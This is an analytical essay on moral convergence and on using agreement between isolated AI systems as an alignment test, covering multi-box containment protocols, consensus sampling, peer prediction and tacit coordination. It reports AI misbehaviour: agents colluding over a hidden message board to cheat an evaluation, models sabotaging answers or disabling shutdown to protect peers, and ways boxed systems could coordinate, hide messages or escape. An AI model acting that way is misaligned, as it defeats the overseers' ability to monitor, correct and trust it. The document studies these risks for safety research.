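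Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) added a third theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit concluded that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain" from different sides. He later restated this Triple Theory in *Responses* (2017), where he says that both Kant's formula and Scanlon's need revising before they support rule consequentialism.

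The hospital's welfare-maximising system doesn't follow any of the theories that Parfit thinks converge. It judges each act by its own results, and Parfit thinks things would probably go worse if everyone did this. It would also differ from his Kantian formula on some ordinary questions of sharing. If several people have equal claims to some goods and the total benefit is the same however they share them, a system that only adds up benefits has no reason to prefer equal shares. Parfit's formula requires equal shares, because nobody could rationally choose a principle that gave people like her less.

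The need for revisions also weakens the claim that the theories already agree. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* points out that Parfit's derivation relies on views about reasons that Kantians may reject. The derivation therefore connects rule consequentialism to a principle that many Kantians don't hold. An AI developer faces the same difficulty, since a system trained on one company's constitution learns the principles in that document, not the revised ones Parfit would have substituted. Parfit also assumes that everyone, whatever they want, has some reason to care about strangers. A system that responded only to its objectives from training might understand his argument without being motivated by it.

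### What people would want if they knew more

We can also look for agreement in people's wishes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would grant his request but not his wish. The AI would apply the same reasoning to much harder questions, including what people would value after learning and arguing together for longer.

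Yudkowsky names three problems that such a prediction can have. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would end up wanting, "muddle" is contradiction among their wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act on wishes that many people strongly share and that have little spread or muddle. A firm, clear preference held by 10% of people could cancel out a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If the predictions became too chaotic, it would shut down or call a programmer.

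The proposal therefore doesn't assume that people would agree about everything, and the AI would do very little if their wishes converged on very little. The more serious problem is that nobody could check whether it had predicted those wishes correctly. People also start out wanting very different things. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation ends.

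How people reflect on their values could determine what they conclude. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people would have to choose how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from their present values they were willing to go. If there are no objective moral facts to guide those choices, people who make them differently have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both came to believe that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences were the most pleasant.

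### Why agreement may not last

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, argue that much thinking about AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would settle on the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They replace the convergence axiom with the assumption that moral disagreement is permanent.

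Leibo and colleagues don't assume that moral views will converge, and they cite research in which disagreements persisted despite more education, information and time to think. Fairness, for example, can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for rank, and people have built whole economic systems around each meaning. This is good evidence against expecting agreement soon. It can't show what would happen under ideal conditions, because nobody has ever reasoned under them, but people who expect convergence lack that evidence too. Leibo and colleagues also don't assume convergence on questions that most people would call factual, though a developer who took that position would struggle to determine an AI's error rate.

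Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says people with different values agree as much as they do now because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is people getting what they want will both support curing common diseases. With far more powerful technology, the first might aim for a life of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might think this worse than an ordinary life. Small differences in values can matter more as technology improves, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions get further apart the longer they walk.

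Agreement between two AI systems may not last when each helps to align a more capable successor. Today's systems have limited powers, so differences in their principles have had few chances to produce different conduct. Two systems could agree throughout testing, and their successors could still disagree once they had more options, even if each successor had learned its predecessor's principles perfectly.

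Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most of its members now disapprove of the practice. AI developers put similar pressure on their models when they retrain them to remove answers that cause public outrage. Companies that fear the same bad publicity may end up with models that give the same answers on controversial subjects, even if the models' constitutions differ.

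### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People who disagree about morality still share laws and hospitals. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different religions and philosophies support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps because it isn't strong enough to win and may break if the balance of power changes. Each side in an overlapping consensus would go on supporting the shared principles even if it became powerful enough to impose its own principles.

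The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described something more modest, which he called "incompletely theorised agreements". Judges who could never agree on a general theory of free speech may still agree that a particular protester should win her case, so they decide the case without settling the theory.

Both kinds of agreement give people a basis for acting now. The hospital can send a patient's results to her doctor without settling whether welfare, rules or consent comes first. But agreement now doesn't guarantee agreement in new cases, because each system's reasons determine what it does next. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) borrows an example of a passenger whose train is late. Engine trouble and a signal failure would explain the delay equally well, but which explanation is right matters a great deal if the passenger wants to know whether the next train will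 be late too.

Rawls's distinction raises a further problem with AI systems, because a system that sincerely supports human oversight would behave the same way as one that accepts it only because it is too weak to resist, while both were weak.

Leibo and colleagues would put less effort into finding shared values and more into ways of handling disagreement, such as courts, legislatures and negotiation. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together because they accept the legislature's procedures. They propose letting different communities shape the behaviour of the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and dividing authority over those systems among several bodies. On this approach, the hospital could do more good by setting up an emergency phone number for its privacy board than by working out which system has the best moral theory.

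Groups can also trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Forethought considers this kind of compromise a more likely route to a very good future than everyone coming to share the correct moral view. Trade works best when the parties care most about different things. In the hospital's emergency, all three systems care about the same records on the same night, so they have less to trade.

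### Would convergence be evidence of moral truth?

Deep disagreement among careful thinkers has long been an argument against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true. Parfit hoped to answer this argument by appealing to convergence. If people start from different premises, reason well and keep reaching the same conclusions, one natural explanation is that the conclusions are correct.

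Baumann replies that even if Kantians and consequentialists agreed on which acts are wrong, they would still contradict each other about why. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. In Copernicus's time, astronomers couldn't tell from the available observations whether his theory or Ptolemy's was right. Baumann argues that if two theories fit all the verdicts equally well and can't both be true, we have no reason to call either true. This is a strong objection to the claim that convergence would reveal the true moral theory. It does less to undermine the verdicts themselves, because someone can know that an act is wrong without knowing why.

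Debunking arguments also threaten the verdicts, because they offer another explanation of why everyone agrees. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. If everyone had taken the pill, their agreement would not be evidence for the belief either. Philosophers such as Richard Joyce and Sharon Street argue that evolution has acted on our moral beliefs in much the same way, by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors to cooperate and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true.

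Language models get much of their morality from human writing, so they inherit whatever influence evolution had on human moral attitudes. Suppose there is a 95% chance that two models would both condemn cruelty if human attitudes to cruelty reflected a moral truth, and a 90% chance if those attitudes were only a product of evolution. Finding that both do would multiply the odds in favour of a moral truth by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from minds with very different origins. Forethought frames the question partly as whether aliens and AIs would converge with humans under the right conditions, but every AI that researchers can currently test has learned from people.

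Past moral progress has similar rival explanations. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, because trade rewards conformity, or because the countries that held them happened to win wars.

Debunking arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would also undermine many non-moral beliefs. Others accept it only for particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolutionary explanations discredit egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Street concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes, in which case the evolutionary origin of those attitudes needn't undermine our moral beliefs.

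A developer who only wants a model to act within values that people accept can set much of this aside. The model learns what people value from human writing, and two models that agree may both have learned it well. But the developer can't present the models' agreement as independent confirmation that those values are right.

### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad worry that a capable AI could come across a debunking argument and abandon the values its developers gave it. It would have an extra reason to abandon them because it would know that people had deliberately shaped them during training. Hiding such arguments from the AI probably wouldn't work for long, and training it to accept only some of them could teach it the wrong lesson. For example, an AI that learned to reject prejudice as a product of tribal instincts might also reject the importance of friends and family.

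One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks rather than to any single AI. The members vote on each action, and the parliament acts only if enough of them agree. An argument that misleads a utilitarian member is less likely to also mislead a Kantian one, so a bad argument should usually lead to deadlock. Developers can fix a deadlock later by changing the members, but they may not be able to undo a catastrophic act.

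Dale and Saad suggest a small test with three copies of GPT-4, which researchers would fine-tune to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by duties and rules) and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give the copies invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad is only a product of evolution. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person is imaginary. If the killing required a unanimous vote, one vote against it would be enough to pass the test.

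Using three copies of one model is a weak version of the idea, because an argument that persuades one member to abandon its assigned outlook could persuade them all. Dale and Saad also mention using different architectures and training data, but separately trained models share many errors too. Letting the members debate would make their reasons easier for people to follow, though it could also lead to groupthink or secret deals. The parliament could vote without debate, but then people would learn less about its reasons.

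Requiring unanimity also blocks good actions. If each member approves a good action 90% of the time, independently of the others, a parliament of three approves it 73% of the time and a parliament of nine only 39%. Dale and Saad recognise that a large parliament might do almost nothing, and suggest testing whether a lower threshold would still be safe. They also accept that the approach suits only situations where waiting is safe, which rules out tasks such as driving on a motorway.

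The hospital's emergency isn't such a situation either. If its three systems formed a parliament that had to be unanimous, the rule-following member's vote alone would block the release of records on Saturday night, and 200 people could die as a result. Dale and Saad suggest a human veto as an additional safeguard, but a veto can only block more actions. The hospital would also need someone on duty with the authority to approve the release.

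## Can agreement between isolated systems serve as a test of alignment?

A parliament of AIs uses agreement to decide when to act. Some researchers go further and treat agreement between systems that can't talk to each other as evidence that they are honest or aligned. Their reasoning is like that of the professor in an old story, whose students miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. The professor puts them in separate rooms and asks each one which tyre it was. Their answers will match if the excuse is true, but probably won't if they made it up.

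But lying students can also give matching answers. They may have heard in the same class that one tyre fails most often, guessed which answer the professor expects, each picked the most obvious tyre, or agreed on a story beforehand. AI systems can likewise agree because of shared training, a shared tendency to give answers the judge will like, an answer obvious enough for all of them to guess, or coordination.

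### Superintelligences in separate boxes

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) applies the tyre story to AI systems that surpass people at every kind of thinking. Developers would keep several very different superintelligences in isolation. The systems could communicate with people or one another only by posting a few fixed types of entry to a shared record. People wouldn't judge the entries, because they might not understand them or might be fooled.

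Each system tries to align itself step by step by requesting changes to its own software or hardware. The others vote on whether each change would help it escape. Once a system considers itself aligned, it posts a written proof, and outside monitors attach a description of its current state. The others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. Systems gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for wrong ones. A system leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems accept its proof. Any system caught hiding a message in its entries is shut down, and the system that reported it earns a very large reward.

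Negozio treats a verdict as correct if a majority of the "consistent group" gives it. This group is the largest set of systems whose verdicts usually match. Agreement within it is supposed to show honesty, because isolated systems have no way to coordinate on a lie.

A theorem supports the idea. If two honest judges make independent mistakes at rates ε₁ and ε₂, then

chance that they agree = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂

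Two judges who are each independently wrong 5% of the time agree 90.5% of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. With ten systems and an agreement threshold just above 70%, the theorem then shows that 114 verdicts are enough to identify the honest group with at least 99% probability.

The test depends mostly on the assumption that dishonest systems will disagree with one another, which is hard to believe. Liars asked separately which tyre was flat can easily name different ones, because a car has four. But a proof is either valid or invalid, so two systems that both reverse the truth always agree, as do two that approve everything. Suppose that half of all proofs are sound, and that four of the ten systems are honest while six approve every proof. Without communicating, the six agree with one another every time and with the honest four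 about half the time, so they become the consistent group and every proof passes.

A system can also stay in an honest group while occasionally lying. If it judges as well as the honest systems but deliberately gives the wrong verdict on one proof in 20, it still agrees with each of them about 86% of the time. The reputation rule makes this worse because it rewards a system for matching the group. A system's best strategy for getting out is to predict the group's verdicts, which is the same as telling the truth only if the group is already honest.

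Negozio replies that there are endless false definitions of "aligned" and only one true one, so isolated systems could agree only on the true one. This argument depends on a conjecture that agents' opinions converge on the truth as they become more intelligent, which is close to the assumption about moral convergence that Leibo and colleagues reject. Negozio also leaves open how to make the systems different enough and how to contain them, and accepts that confining many systems raises the risk that at least one escapes.

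An optional safeguard looks sounder than the main protocol. Developers would run several separate groups, and each group's finalist would audit the full records of the others before developers released any finalist. One aligned finalist could then block the rest, so safety would require only one honest objection rather than an honest majority.

### Two AIs that read each other's source code

A proposal from an online forum uses only two boxed AIs, built by separate teams. Each reads the other's source code and argues that the other is or isn't aligned, and human experts check the argument. If both pass, the developers keep one at random and destroy the other. The AI chosen for destruction may change its verdict first, and an AI that convincingly shows that the other is misaligned gets a 2% chance of release.

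If two misaligned AIs vouch for each other, each has a 50% chance of surviving the draw. The loser then has no reason to stay loyal, since exposing the other gives it a 2% chance of release instead of none. So two AIs with conflicting goals might expose each other. But because they have read each other's code, they could also predict each other's choices and, without communicating, settle on a bargain in which the survivor pursues both sets of goals. Both would then gain more from staying silent than from a 2% chance of release.

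Two approvals are therefore weak evidence that either AI is aligned. An accusation could be much more useful, because experts can check the flaw it describes regardless of the accuser's motives. The drawback is a real 2% chance of releasing a system that somebody has just shown to be dangerous, or that has fooled the experts into thinking it is dangerous.

### Keeping the answer on which variants meet

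*Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization* suggests using agreement to test whether an AI has understood an instruction. The theory is that an instruction can be misunderstood in many ways but understood correctly in only one. For example, a developer who wants the bowling balls cleared from a room asks four slightly different AIs to remove all spherical objects. Two plan to remove only the balls, one plans to also remove the lamps, and one plans to also remove people's heads. The developer keeps the plan that appears twice.

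Checking whether the variants agree would catch mistakes that come from random differences between them, but not mistakes they share from training. The post acknowledges that most variants can agree on a wrong interpretation, and that powerful AIs might guess that the others exist and cooperate with them. It suggests wording the instruction differently for each variant, such as "remove all round objects" or "remove all sports equipment". An interpretation that variants reach from several wordings is less likely to come from a quirk of one phrase, though it could still come from something all the variants learned.

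*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* also suggests having the copies use different methods to reach an answer. A developer could ask one copy of an AI for the result of a physics simulation and another to write a simulator, without telling either about the other request. People can inspect the simulator and test it on existing data, so if its result matched the first copy's answer, they would have more to rely on than the two copies' claims.

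### Can the same rule support both sides?

In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Barstad looks for contradictions instead of agreement. An AI has to break an argument into small steps, and a separate program predicts whether human reviewers would accept each step. A scoring rule combines these predictions into a score for the whole argument. The developer then asks for the best possible argument that a claim is true and the best possible argument that it's false. If both score highly, the rule has too much "wiggle room", and a high score is only weak evidence that an argument's conclusion is true.

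This test directly addresses an AI's tendency to please the judge. The AI is supposed to please the reviewers as much as it can when arguing each side, and the test measures whether it can do so when the truth isn't on its side. As with Gorbett and colleagues' paired claims, a contradiction proves that something is wrong, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the conclusion is right, because a rule that gives points only to arguments for one side would also pass.

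Barstad's remedy is to restrict the kinds of rule that AIs may propose, for example by limiting the length of the rules or the questions put to reviewers. The developer then applies the same test to these restrictions by asking AIs to search the permitted rules for two that favour opposite conclusions. If the AIs find such a pair, the restrictions still leave room for bias.

The test works only if the AI tries equally hard to argue for each side. An AI that wanted people to believe a false claim could argue well for it and badly against it, and the rule would appear to allow a convincing argument for only one side. Barstad leaves open how to ensure equal effort. A developer could use rival AIs for the two sides, but they might share a preference or coordinate.

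### Returning only what several models might have said

Some faults can't be found by inspecting a model's output. For example, a model can undetectably hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares how likely several models were to produce the same output.

Suppose a developer has three models and believes that at least two are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it, then asks all three how probable that answer was. It accepts the answer with probability

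(average of the two lowest probabilities) / (average of all three)

If all three models give an answer the same probability, the procedure always accepts it. If one model gives the answer a probability of 1 in 100 and the other two each give it 1 in 100,000, the procedure accepts it only 0.3% of the time. After rejecting R answers, the procedure returns nothing.

For any set of outputs that counts as unsafe, the guarantee is

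risk of the combined system ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

where s is the number of models assumed to be safe, here two. If those two each produce an unsafe answer once in a million times and R is 10, the combined risk is at most 10 in a million, whatever the third model does. The developer doesn't have to define "unsafe" in advance.

The method is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answers. If the two safe models' probabilities overlap by 20%, the chance that the algorithm returns nothing after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or 35% for 10 rounds. Bringing that below 1% takes 44 rounds and raises the limit on risk to 44 in a million. For long pieces of text, even harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm almost never answers. The developer also needs access to each model's output probabilities.

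Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images for 30 prompts, using two ordinary sources and a hostile one that hid a made-up credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. With R = 1 it returned nothing for 37% of prompts, and with R = 4 it always returned an image. They describe the test as a sanity check because they made the hostile source easy to recognise by its probabilities.

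Of the proposals here, this one makes the most modest claim about agreement and has the best support. It doesn't require the models' errors to be independent, and the unsafe models can't break the limit on risk by coordinating. But shared training can make the limit useless. If the same trick gets every model to write dangerous instructions, the "safe" models' risk on that prompt is already high, so a limit of R times that risk gives no protection. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on models from many developers.

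*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for refusing to answer too often, and proposes a version that always returns an answer. After R rejections, it picks one of the rejected answers. This adds a term to the risk limit equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the risk of the answer picked afterwards. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten rounds all fail 99% of the time, so the extra term is nearly the full risk of that answer. Returning nothing is inconvenient, but it is the safe response when the models don't overlap.

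### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A vote rewards a system for saying what the others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a subtler score called peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys without an answer key. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one system is to give a certain answer, then makes a new estimate after reading another system's answer. The second system earns

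score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

It earns about 1.1 points if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, and nothing if the estimate doesn't change. An informed answer can score well even when it differs from the one being predicted, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often tell where others will make mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it further on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The second round restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert model used in the ranking had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked on models more than 100 times larger than the expert.

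If all the systems start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no system can expect to gain by lying while the others tell the truth. A second theorem allows different starting beliefs if the pool of systems is large and varied. Both theorems cover a system that lies on its own, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research. Systems that all swapped "safe" and "unsafe" would still predict one another perfectly, and an expert that had learned the pattern would reward them for it. Shared mistakes cause the same problem without collusion, because a common misconception also makes answers predictable.

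### Obvious answers and leaky boxes

Negozio and the post on AI variants both use the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because it stands out. For example, two strangers who would win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100, though those numbers are no more correct than any others.

Language models can also give matching answers without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models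 from the same family matched one another most often. More reasoning didn't help, and one model wrote long justifications before choosing whatever came first in a shuffled list.

The simple picking result is the most damaging to tests based on agreement, because those models weren't trying to match. Isolated judges that are unsure about a proof might all fall back on the same habit, such as approving anything that looks careful.

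Isolated systems might also share a reluctance to condemn other systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, for instance by deliberately putting errors in its answers or disabling a shutdown process. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, supports this finding but detected no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired, so the behavior may not be loyalty among AIs. Even so, a model that is reluctant to get others shut down is a poor judge in a protocol that destroys any system that fails.

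Isolation may also fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and the research group Redwood Research on an incident at OpenAI. During one week in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI has said its agents had been using such boards in training since May.

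The incident shows that putting systems in separate sandboxes is not enough to establish that their answers are independent. It doesn't show that very different systems would collude in a multi-box protocol, because the agents were mostly copies of one internal model and nobody had asked them to judge one another's alignment. Negozio dismisses undetected hidden messages, arguing that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it, but a system can receive a message and choose not to report it.

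### Different methods with the same weaknesses

Developers could try to make agreement more informative by aligning each system with a different method. This helps more if the methods fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai compared seven methods across seven conditions in which a method might fail.

Most of the techniques appear earlier in this reference. The other two are representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

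| Technique | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Deception early in training | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier than doing | Training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
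| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique may fail under that condition. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. All three are cheap and fit easily into current training, and Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to that shared training process. If one system learned from human feedback and another from AI feedback, their agreement would do little to rule out the five conditions under which both techniques may fail.

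Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness in the table, so agreement between systems aligned by those two methods should be stronger evidence of alignment. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two methods, but they know of no highly capable general system trained through debate. If both systems started from the same pretrained model, they could still share any errors it had learned.

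The table records Dung and Mai's judgments, not measurements. They call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain, and say that their list of failure conditions isn't exhaustive. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared failure condition also doesn't mean that two techniques would go wrong on the same question, or equally often. The comparison gives developers good reason not to assume that their techniques fail independently, but it doesn't measure how independent the failures are.

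### What a stronger test would need

A better test would help distinguish between the rival explanations for agreement. Suppose several AI judges have to decide which of 600 models have a hidden flaw. The organisers have trained flaws into 300 of them and kept the list secret, so they can measure how often two judges miss the same flaw. If that never happens in 300 cases, the true rate is probably below about 1%. With only 30 flawed models, finding no shared misses would still be compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

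Each judge should say what the flaw is as well as whether there is one. Two judges can easily match by chance on a yes-or-no verdict, but they are much less likely to invent the same detailed flaw. They should also commit to their answers before anyone compares them. A judge could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its answer mixed with random digits, which hides the answer so that other judges can't copy it and makes it impractical to change later. The judges could still have agreed on answers beforehand, so the organisers would also have to monitor every connection between them.

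The organisers could test whether judges are guessing the obvious answer by including questions that have no right answer, such as which tyre was flat on a car that never had a puncture. The judges' rate of agreement on these questions would show how much agreement guessing alone produces. The organisers could also test whether a judge is trying to please them by telling it in some runs that they hope a model will pass, and in others that they hope it will fail. If the judge is honest, its verdict should be the same either way.

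The test also needs cases where the judges' principles lead to different answers. A welfare-maximising system and a rule-following system should disagree about releasing the hospital's records on Saturday night. If both release them, or both wait, at least one isn't acting on the principle its developers intended, and something the systems have in common may be causing both decisions. Their agreement in ordinary cases would be stronger evidence of alignment if they disagreed in cases like this one.

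Separate data and developers are the hardest requirement to meet. Judges with different company names may still share data or developers, so the organisers would need records of where each judge's weights, training text and feedback came from. Ideally they would train some judges on text that the others had never seen, although the people who wrote the two sets of text could still share a misconception.

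Organisers could include flaws that nobody thought to plant by adding older models whose faults were discovered only after release. The judges' training data would have to end before anyone reported those faults.
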